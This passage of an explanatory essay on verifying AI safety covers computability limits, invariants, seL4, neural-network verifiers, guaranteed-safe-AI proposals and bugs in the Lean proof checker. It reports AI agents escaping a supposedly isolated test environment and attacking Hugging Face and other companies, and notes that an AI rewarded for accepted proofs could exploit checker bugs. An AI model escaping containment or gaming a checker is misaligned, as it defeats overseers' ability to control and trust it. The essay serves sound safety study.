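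The teapot comparison is fairer when applied to a detailed story. Yudkowsky and Soares devote a third of their book to a fictional AI called Sable, and the chance that events will follow that plot is tiny, as it is for any long and specific prediction. But the general claim would be true if any one of many such stories came true, so it can be far more probable than each of them. Showing that every particular story is improbable therefore doesn't show that the general claim is. Showing that the danger isn't like the teapot gives us a reason to investigate it, but is far from showing that every superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone.

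## What computability theory rules out

A company's safety claim may be that no input from a stated set makes its system violate a stated specification. Several recent papers use computability theory, the study of which questions a mechanical procedure can answer, to argue that nobody can ever verify that an advanced AI system is safe. The classical theorems behind these papers are correct, but they concern procedures that would have to work for every possible program, while a developer has to prove something about only one program.

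### Σ1 and Π1 statements

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, begin with a check that always ends. Anyone can run a program P on an input x for s steps and see whether it has violated its specification by then. If it has, we write Viol(P, x, s). Without the limit on steps the check might go on forever, because a program that has behaved well so far may still be running. "P is unsafe" and "P is safe" then become:

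∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s), "for some input x and some number of steps s, P has violated its specification"

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s), "for every input x and every number of steps s, P has not violated its specification"

"P is unsafe" is a Σ1 statement, meaning that some number passes a mechanical check, and "P is safe" is a Π1 statement, meaning that every number passes one. Each number encodes both an input and a number of steps. The letters come from an older notation that treated "some" as a kind of sum and "every" as a kind of product. The 1 means the statement doesn't mix the two.

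A Σ1 statement is a claim that some number has a certain property, and a Π1 statement is a claim that every number does, where a machine can check any given number in finite time. A single example is enough to prove a true Σ1 statement, but a true Π1 statement needs a general proof because there are infinitely many numbers to check.

Kang and Kim use this difference to compare two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that another internal model had produced. In both cases a model proposed candidates, and a mechanical check picked out the ones that worked. The claim that a proof exists is a Σ1 statement, so a mathematician needs only one correct proof, just as an attacker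 needs only one success. But OpenAI needed every escape attempt to fail. It had tested the environment, but the agents got out by combining vulnerabilities it hadn't known about.

People run a program in a closed environment so that they don't have to know what the program will do. Kang and Kim point out that the developer must then show that every way out passes through something that blocks forbidden actions. If nobody can list all the ways out, showing this is as hard as showing that the program itself is safe.

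### Why no procedure can sort every program

Suppose someone claims to have a procedure that reads any program and always correctly outputs "safe" or "unsafe". We can show that it doesn't exist by using a result that Alan Turing proved, in a slightly different form, in 1936. No procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. The argument is short:

1. Suppose a procedure D always correctly outputs "stops" or "never stops" for any program and any input.
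2. Write a program G that takes the code of a program and uses D to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own code. If D outputs "stops", G loops forever. If D outputs "never stops", G stops.
3. Run G on its own code. If D outputs "stops", G never stops, and if D outputs "never stops", G stops. D is wrong either way, so there is no such procedure.

Let C be any computation, and let Q be a program that violates the specification, for instance by emailing a donor's home address to a stranger. We can build a new program that runs C in a simulation with no outside effects, then runs Q if C stops. If C stops, the new program emails the address, so it is unsafe. If C never stops, the new program never reaches Q, so it is safe. A procedure that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe could therefore determine whether any given computation stops, which Turing showed to be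 impossible.

Kang and Kim state the two assumptions the argument needs. At least one program must violate the specification, and running C before Q must neither cause a violation nor prevent the one Q causes. Both assumptions hold for most rules people would want an AI system to follow. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, made the argument well known in discussions of AI. In that paper, the violation was an act that harms people.

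A procedure can still catch every unsafe program eventually, by trying more and more inputs for more and more steps, but no procedure can eventually confirm every safe program. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for violations until one of the two produced a result, and so decide whether any given program is safe, which is impossible.

A better search doesn't remove this limit. Kang and Kim consider an AI tester that proposes inputs and stops after a number of tries that it can calculate in advance for each program. However well its makers train it, it will report no violation for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could add a table of them to the tester and would then have the procedure that can't exist.

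### Programs that search for counterexamples

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a simple example based on Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds a counterexample. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

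He also ran this program through a test that approves any program that hasn't misbehaved within a set number of steps. The test approved it at every limit up to a million steps, by which point the program had checked every even number up to 2,000,004. At step 1,001, the same test caught a program that was looking for a square number of at least one million. The test can only catch violations that occur within its step limit.

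The Goldbach program shows how hard it can be to prove a simple program safe, but it doesn't show that a proof is impossible. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would prove the program safe, just as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has already done for a program that misbehaves only if it finds a zero off the line. A weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeated factors count, so 8, or 2 × 2 × 2, has three.) In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved this for all large enough even numbers, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. According to *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then proved it for every even number greater than 2, without that assumption. A program that misbehaves only if it finds a counterexample to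 this weaker conjecture is therefore safe, and anyone can check the proof.

Turing's theorem doesn't prevent these proofs, because it rules out only a single procedure that is right about all programs. For any one program, either a procedure that always outputs "safe" or one that always outputs "unsafe" gives the right answer, though we may not know which. Kang and Kim make the same point and conclude that developers should build a system so that it has a safety proof from the start, usually by means of an invariant.

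Some safe programs can't be proved safe from a given set of axioms. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs from the usual axioms of mathematics and misbehaves only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove their own consistency, so nobody can prove the program safe from those axioms. Stronger axioms could prove it safe, but someone could then write a similar program that searches through proofs from the stronger axioms. Few developers would need such a program, so this is a weak reason to expect that a useful system can't be proved safe.

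Pérez-Acle says that the Collatz conjecture would serve as well as Goldbach's, but that is less clear. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. A counterexample might be a number whose sequence grows forever, and a program following that sequence could never report this. The conjecture combines "every" and "some" (for every starting number, some step reaches 1), so it isn't plainly a Π1 statement.

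### What a finite record can confirm

Many rules for AI systems have this mixed form. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who decides which programs written by an AI assistant may run, and who accepts only evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. He calls a group of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every program in the group and never does so for any other. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the group. His results for three rules, and for versions of them with a time limit, are:

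| Rule | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied only to the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but for some programs this takes about T steps |

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program will email a donor's address by running it until it does, but running it for any finite time can't confirm that it never will.

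Leaks are harder to confirm. Suppose a program holds a secret, either 0 or 1, and outsiders can read only the report it publishes. If the report starts with a 5 for one secret and a 7 for the other, the program has leaked. But suppose the program publishes a 0 when the secret is 0, and when the secret is 1 it first runs some computation and publishes a 0 only if that computation stops. If the computation never stops, the report stays empty when the secret is 1, so the program leaks. To confirm the leak, the gatekeeper would have to confirm that the computation never stops, and no procedure can do that for every computation.

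The gatekeeper can't always confirm that a program breaks the rule about answering requests, or that it follows the rule, because either can depend on a computation never stopping. A program that answers only after a computation has stopped breaks the rule if the computation never stops. Suppose instead that a program handles request number n by running a computation for n steps, and answers unless the computation has stopped by then. This program answers every request only if the computation never stops.

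Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A short record can then confirm compliance. But the program may still email a forbidden address after publishing its statement, so a requirement of this kind can't always replace a prohibition.

However, the gatekeeper doesn't have to sort programs perfectly. It can approve only those it can prove safe and refuse the rest, including some safe ones. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they are added to the core of an operating system. When he examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, his proof methods certified, without error, that 98.2% of them never perform the forbidden action.

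### Finite machines

A common reply to these theorems is that they concern idealized computers with unlimited memory, while real computers are finite. Kang and Kim accept that Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines. A machine with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it gets no new input and runs for 2ⁿ steps, it must return to an earlier state. From then on it repeats itself, so if it hasn't misbehaved by then, it never will.

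A similar argument applies to a language model that writes at most a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words). If we also fix any random choices it makes, we can try every 100-token prompt to find out whether any of them makes it print a particular address. The question is therefore decidable, meaning that some procedure will eventually answer it correctly.

But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens. If a trillion computers had each tried a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have tried fewer than 10⁴². Many models accept prompts thousands of times longer. To cover all these prompts, a developer needs a general argument, as mathematicians did for infinitely many zeros.

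A checker can often avoid trying every case. If a program contains no instruction for sending email and can't create one, we can tell by reading it that it will never send any. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both right about every program and much faster than running it. Suppose a checker predicts whether programs will perform the forbidden action within their first T steps. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well within T steps, the program has time to make the prediction false. So a checker that is always right must take about T steps on this program, which is about as long as running it. For a machine with n bits of memory, T may have to be as large as 2ⁿ.

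He tested each of eight checkers against a program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time was right. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that called every program unsafe.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives another reply to people who hope to escape the theorems by restricting AI to finite machines. He concedes that a procedure can decide whether any one finite system is safe, but says it may take impossibly long, as checking the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions he counts in chess would. He then cites a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. That is true,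 but a developer who knows which hardware the system will run on doesn't need such a procedure. The better objection is that checking even one system may take too long.

### Random programs and hostile ones

Programs that do the opposite of what a checker predicts are unusual, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs perform the forbidden action. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% did, most of them almost immediately. At every length, the median first violation came between the second and sixth steps.

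A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. So the programs that defeat a reasonably long test are mostly designed to do so, and the obstacle in the theorems comes from these programs rather than typical ones.

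Even with limits of 64 steps or more, the confidentiality test wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept their secret. Pérez-Acle examined those that failed the longest tests and found that each one published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

These figures probably make testing look somewhat better than it is. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose behavior he couldn't determine, some of which may misbehave very late. He also acknowledges that random strings of instructions are unlike the programs that people or AI systems write. Still, the results suggest that a test's reliability depends greatly on whether anyone is trying to get an unsafe program past it. Some people are certainly looking for inputs that a public chatbot's developers missed.

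### Other impossibility results

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an AI system can't be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

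Panigrahy and Sharan's proof uses a program that runs the AI system on the program's own code. If the system outputs that the program always stops, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops. An accurate system can't output that the program stops, because the program would then loop forever and the answer would be false. The program therefore does stop, and anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove it, though the system can never give that answer. They extend the result from whether a program stops to whether it enters a harmful state.

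The proof is correct, but its definition of "human-level" excludes a system that misses a single problem, even if it is better than every mathematician at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system might solve a vast number of interesting problems. The person's advantage also comes entirely from assuming that the system is accurate. Without that assumption, she has proved only that the program stops if the system is accurate, and an AI system could prove that too.

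*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) concludes that a fixed verifier can't certify that all complex responses follow a policy, but this doesn't follow from the paper's theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that a fixed set of axioms can't prove that any particular text has a complexity above a certain level. Hasan's theorem is that, above some level of complexity, a fixed verifier can't prove that a particular response both follows the policy and is that complex. This is true, but only because the verifier can't prove that the response is that complex. It may still be able to prove that the response follows the policy. If the policy forbids the word "password", for example, a program can read through a million random letters and prove that the word isn't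 among them, even if nobody can prove that the letters have high complexity.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite their own code. He shows that, for some ways of rewriting, no procedure can tell for every system whether its next version will keep a given safety property. He concludes that a lasting guarantee is available only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. This does not follow, because the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular systems. Suppose a translation program adds one phrase to its dictionary every night. If its updates can only add phrases, and nothing in it can send email, we can prove that no later version will send any, even though its behavior keeps changing.

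### The claim that no useful network can be safe

Yao (2025) makes the most sweeping claim, in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*. Universal approximators are families of neural networks that can match any continuous function as closely as we like if the network is large enough. Yao argues that every useful network of this kind must have catastrophic failures almost everywhere, and that perfect alignment is therefore impossible.

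Yao uses "catastrophe" to mean a sharp change in output after a small change in input. Such a change can be harmless. A thermostat, for example, is supposed to switch the heating on when the temperature falls below 20 degrees. So even if Yao had proved that networks are full of such changes, it wouldn't follow that they are unsafe.

Yao's proof of the claim also fails. It starts from the fact that large networks can approximate functions that change sharply, and concludes that every useful network does so. But a network of any size can also compute a constant function, if the weights in its last layer are zero. Yao argues that useful networks are different because real tasks require sharp changes, and cites as evidence adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. These examples suggest the opposite, because the correct answer doesn't change.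 If a slightly altered picture of a panda makes a network answer "gibbon", the correct answer is still "panda", so the network changed its answer where the task required it to stay the same.

Yao's figures have similar problems. For networks made of straight pieces, which include many modern ones, Yao counts points near the joins between pieces as catastrophic. The slope changes at a join, but the output doesn't jump. For instance, the function that gives 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged has a join at 0, but moving its input by 0.01 never changes its output by more than 0.01. Yao still calculates that over 40% of the input space of a network with 100 neurons and two inputs is "catastrophically unstable".

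Another of Yao's formulas limits a safe network to a complexity of about 0.00003, where Yao measures complexity by the number of neurons or parameters. By that standard, even a single neuron that always outputs zero is unsafe. The same formula implies that the unstable share of a network approaches 100% as the disturbance to the input shrinks to zero, while the formula behind the 40% figure implies that the share approaches zero. Only the second result makes sense, because inputs within a tiny distance of a point are also within any larger distance of it.

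Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, and explains that the inputs people normally use occupy only a small part of the input space. That may be true, but it leaves adversarial examples as the only real evidence for the claim. They show that many trained networks are unreliable, but not that every useful network must be.

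## Proving that a particular system is safe

Turing's theorem doesn't prevent a developer from proving that a particular program is safe. But if the program can receive infinitely many inputs and run forever, the proof can't check every run individually. It usually relies on an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, remains true after every step and rules out a violation.

### How an invariant works

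Suppose the charity allows its AI agent to send at most 50 emails a day, and puts a small program between the agent and the mail server to enforce the limit. The program keeps two whole numbers, *sent* and *left*. Each morning *sent* is 0 and *left* is 50. Whenever the agent asks to send an email, the program follows one rule:

if *left* > 0, send the email, add 1 to *sent* and subtract 1 from *left*; otherwise do nothing

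A violation is any state in which *sent* is more than 50. The obvious candidate for an invariant is "*sent* is at most 50". It is true in the morning and excludes a violation, but we can't show that every step preserves it. If *sent* were 50 and *left* were 3, the next request would raise *sent* to 51. The program never reaches that state, but nothing in the candidate rules it out. A stronger property does:

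*sent* + *left* = 50, and *left* ≥ 0

1. It is true at the start, because 0 + 50 = 50.
2. Every step preserves it. If *left* is above 0, the program adds 1 to one number and subtracts 1 from the other, so the sum is still 50, and *left* can't fall below 0. If *left* is 0, nothing changes.
3. It excludes a violation. Since *sent* equals 50 − *left*, and *left* is never negative, *sent* is never more than 50.

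As Kang and Kim explain, each of these checks concerns a single state or a single step, so we can make it by reading the code, without running the program. The property holds at the start and each step preserves it, so by mathematical induction it holds after any number of steps. The same short proof covers a day with three requests or three trillion. It also holds however the agent chooses its requests, provided that every email the agent sends has to go through this program.

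Finding the right invariant is usually the hard part, but a computer can check one that a programmer proposes. The notes for version 4.34.0 of Lean (2026) include a function that goes through a list of numbers, doubles each one and adds the result to a running total. The programmer writes into the code the invariant that the total is even. Lean then works out what has to be proved, proves what it can automatically and leaves the rest to the programmer.

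A developer looking for a safety proof and an attacker looking for a harmful input each need to succeed only once, and neither knows in advance how long the search will take. If both succeed, something is wrong with the proof or its assumptions.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The best-known program to be proved correct is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's code always does what its specification requires, which implies that it never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. One of their slides summarizes the result as "0 bugs", with the footnote "conditions apply".

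Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code and took 200,000 lines, which would fill about 3,500 printed pages. The proof left out the 1,200 lines that start the system up and some code written directly in the processor's instructions. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, puts the part specific to seL4 at about 11 person-years.

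The original proof assumed that the hardware works and that the compiler correctly translates C into machine instructions. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler for some types of processor by verifying the machine instructions themselves. But seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that faults may remain in three parts that people review by hand: the startup code, the handwritten processor code and the code that manages the processor's fast memory.

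This kind of proof was impractical for most software when one small program took twenty person-years. That has changed because AI systems can now write the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude took a few weeks to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Claude wrote about a billion lines of proof, according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

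The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Such tests show only that the inputs tried caused no crash, so Claude wrote proofs that cover every input up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs built from the libraries, no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This is a universal statement about a finite set of inputs, but the number of inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could ever test them all.

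The claim has other limits besides the cap on input size. Each test program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. The proofs don't cover the different machine instructions that other processors need, including those in most laptops, or parts of a library that the test programs never use. A library that never crashes may also give wrong answers. Some proofs are about a version that Claude had repaired, so people still running the old version get no guarantee.

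Keles argues that people should name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". He recalls that readers used to assume a verified system had interesting properties, because the proofs took a lot of work and other experts examined them. Readers can no longer assume this now that AI produces proofs in bulk. Gunton (2026) discusses an example in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*. Succinct Labs had announced a project to "formally verify the correctness" of the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer carried out a computation correctly. The project established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but it still had a bug.

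### What verifiers prove about neural networks

People wrote the instructions in these projects' programs for a purpose, and that purpose often suggests an invariant. A neural network is made of millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can tell from them why it should behave well. But a trained network is still an exact mathematical function, so we can prove things about it.

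The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the network's answer. If f(x) is the answer for input x, and ε is the largest change allowed, the claim is:

∀x′ (distance(x, x′) ≤ ε → f(x′) = f(x)), "every input within distance ε of x gets the same answer as x"

For a picture of a panda, ε might allow each pixel to become up to 1% brighter or darker. A proof would rule out every adversarial example within that range.

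A very small network shows how a verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, can cover infinitely many inputs. Let the network take one number x and compute

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Each "max" is one neuron, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Suppose a y above 0.5 counts as "yes", and we want to prove that the result is "yes" for every x within 1.2 of 2 (from 0.8 to 3.2).

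The quickest method is to bound each neuron separately. The first outputs between 0.8 and 3.2, and the second between 0 and 2.2, so y lies between 0.8 − 2.2 = −1.4 and 3.2 − 0 = 3.2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y is above 0.5, because they don't account for both neurons receiving the same x. The verifier therefore splits the range in two. If x is at most 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x, which is at least 0.8. If x is more than 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. In both cases y is above 0.5, which completes the proof.

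Every neuron that may be either on or off doubles the number of possible cases. With 300 such neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of these cases by finding tighter bounds, but they can't always do so. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no one has found a fast method. Like Turing's theorem, this result is about methods that have to work in every case, and many particular networks are much easier to verify.

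Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons. They proved, for example, that one network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. This property is more useful than local robustness because it specifies the correct answer. If a network mistakes a picture of a panda for a gibbon, a proof of local robustness shows only that it will make the same mistake about all similar pictures.

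Verifiers have since handled much larger networks. In 2022 the organizers of an annual competition for verifiers included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to slight changes to every pixel. The best verifiers solved some of the problems. But some language models have more than a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

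For language models, specifying what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than size. A slightly darker picture of a panda still shows a panda, but adding the word "not" to an instruction should change the response. The harmful request that a developer most wants to rule out may also be unlike any the developer has thought of. Before anyone can prove a language model safe, they need a specification that requires more than giving similar inputs the same answer.

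### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a network's output does not cover the effects of that output in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes to cover them with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it may limit the probability of harm instead of proving that harm is impossible.

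An automatic cart in a warehouse might have the specification that it never hits anyone while it is moving. The cart travels at 2 meters per second and can stop within one second and 1 meter. Nobody can predict where the workers will walk, so the world model allows them to move in any direction at up to 3 meters per second. While the cart is stopping, the gap between it and a worker can shrink by at most 1 + 3 = 4 meters. If the cart brakes whenever anyone comes within 5 meters, it will always stop with at least 1 meter to spare.

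Even if a neural network chooses the cart's route, the developer can have a small program control the brakes, as the charity did with its email, and prove that this program always brakes in time. The proof doesn't have to cover the network, however large or obscure it is, as long as the network can't override the brakes.

Critics object that nobody can write a reliable world model for an open environment, where new kinds of things keep turning up. Somebody may ride a scooter through the warehouse at 6 meters per second, step out from behind a shelf 2 meters ahead of the cart, or spill oil where the cart needs to brake. A model of public roads would have to include toddlers, deer and vehicles that nobody has invented yet. If the model leaves such things out, the proof is still valid, but it applies only to the simpler world that the model describes.

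Part of the reply is that a world model doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, in as much detail as the setting calls for. Where the designers are unsure, they should if possible make the model overly cautious by including more futures than will occur. The warehouse model could allow for people moving at 10 meters per second. Then the gap could shrink by 11 meters, and the cart would have to brake at 12 meters. That covers the scooter, but the cart would stop much more often. The cart could also slow down near shelves.

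Other supporters of such proofs accept that nobody can prove safety in general in an open world, but think that proofs can still remove particular dangers. Code that no hacker can break into is worth having, even though a hacker can still trick an employee into revealing a password. On this view, people should describe a system as safe given a stated list of assumptions, and measure progress by how short they can make the list.

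These replies are convincing for carts and other machines with narrow tasks and easily defined harms. They are much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. "Never help anyone make a biological weapon" is a reasonable rule, but turning it into a specification requires an exact definition of "help". A student and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus, and someone may combine a dozen harmless answers into something dangerous. Making the chatbot more cautious doesn't solve this, because if it refused every question that could possibly contribute to harm, it would refuse nearly all of them.

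Writing world models by hand would take far too long for most tasks, so researchers want AI systems to learn them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a model people can analyze formally, and that keep correcting it as they gain experience. It cites recent methods for measuring how much accuracy a learned model loses by simplifying, but presents the complete system as a vision. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors in what the system observes, remembers or learns from feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. Planning adds another risk, because a planner picks the plan its model rates highest, and a plan may get that rating because the model is wrong about it.

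### Where risk remains after a proof

Suppose a developer does have a specification and a proof, and a computer has checked the proof. Kang and Kim identify four conditions that still have to hold before anyone can conclude that the deployed system is safe:

- The verifier, here meaning the program that checks the proof, accepts only correct proofs.
- The theory, meaning the axioms and rules the proof uses, is consistent.
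- The definitions in the proof mean what people think they mean.
- The mathematical model matches the system that people actually use.

The claim that a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof is itself a universal statement about a program. In 2026, people and AI systems found several counterexamples to this claim in Lean, whose central checking program is called the kernel. In December 2025, Kleppmann had written in *Prediction* that getting an invalid proof past a proof checker is "virtually impossible" because the checker is a small, verified program.

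On July 22, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use this bug to make it accept any theorem. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance and which Lean accepted. Lean's creator explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the disproof exploited a different bug, a missing check on some unusual definitions. That bug also allowed a proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which every other statement follows, including that an unsafe program is safe. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving the report.

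People can guard against such bugs by running a second checker that someone else wrote. But a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, also accepted the Collatz file, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The false proof had to exploit separate bugs in two programs, which is much harder than exploiting one, but possible.

Version 4.34.0, released in September, fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. One involved overflowing a counter and needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. According to the Lean project, all three required deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for mathematicians checking their own work. An AI system rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof is an untrusted source in this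 sense, because exploiting a bug in the checker would earn it the same reward as a correct proof.

Some bugs can mislead readers without affecting the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reported an error in how Lean handled pieces of text. The error made Lean appear to approve a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was only a few lines long, whereas Anthropic's real proof in Lean takes 13 million lines.

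Lean's developers responded in part by proving properties of the checkers. The new checker con-leche is written in Lean, and Claude proved that it is consistent, under close supervision by the engineer Joachim Breitner. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, this removes programming mistakes in the checker itself as a source of false proofs. But the official kernel checked Claude's proof, so anyone who relies on that proof still trusts the official kernel. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions may also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into a second programming language with a different compiler. A false proof would now have to exploit a weakness in every one of these programs, whether the same weakness or different ones.

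Claude's proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, which leads to Kang and Kim's condition about the theory. They show that for Π1 safety claims, the axioms need only be consistent. Suppose the axioms prove that a program is safe, but it is in fact unsafe. Then some input makes it violate its specification after finitely many steps. Writing out those steps would prove, from the same axioms, that the program is unsafe, so the axioms would prove a contradiction. So if the axioms are consistent, a program that they prove safe really is safe, at least as the proof describes it.

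By Gödel's theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency. This is probably the least worrying of the four conditions, though, because developers who use proofs can all rely on the same universal statement, that the axioms are consistent, instead of trusting a new one for every new program. Mathematicians have studied the axioms for a century without finding a contradiction.

Definitions cause more trouble in practice. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture in Lean as a test. When Lean subtracts a larger whole number from a smaller one, the result is 0. Where the conjecture requires two numbers to be equal, Karazoupis required only that subtracting one from the other give 0, so 3 + 3 counted as a way of making 20, because 6 − 20 comes out as 0. All six checking programs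 accepted the proof, correctly, because the misstated claim is true. But 3 + 3 equals only one of the first 999,998 even numbers the claim covers, which start at 6.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn of a related problem when AI systems translate ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. They found that the Lean proof OpenAI published for a result about the flow of fluids doesn't correspond to the written proof it was supposed to confirm. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof can still show that it is true, but not that the written argument works. Likewise, how a computer reached the conclusion of a safety proof doesn't matter, but someone has to read the specification and every definition it uses. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends extra tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and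 notes that people had not yet done these systematically for the 722 papers OpenAI released in October.

A specification can also leave something out even if everything it states is correct, as when the charity forbids its agent from emailing addresses but not from deleting the database. Trustworthy Systems compares a specification to a contract, in which people may write something they didn't mean or leave out something they meant to include.

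Unlike a proof in pure mathematics, a safety proof is useful only if the real machine can do nothing that the mathematical model of it leaves out. A proof about software, for instance, normally assumes that a computer's memory keeps whatever the program stores there. But in some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row, and attackers have used this to take control of computers. Proofs about neural networks have a similar problem, because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers while real computers round them off. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used the rounding errors to construct adversarial examples for networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

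In several tests in 2026, AI agents attacked real companies' computers from settings that the testers wrongly believed were isolated from the outside world. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the isolated setting could have been valid without preventing these attacks. Developers can share a proof checker, axioms and many definitions, and so benefit from everyone else's scrutiny of them. But each developer must examine and test their own system to find out whether the proof's model matches it.

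## What a record of tests without failure supports

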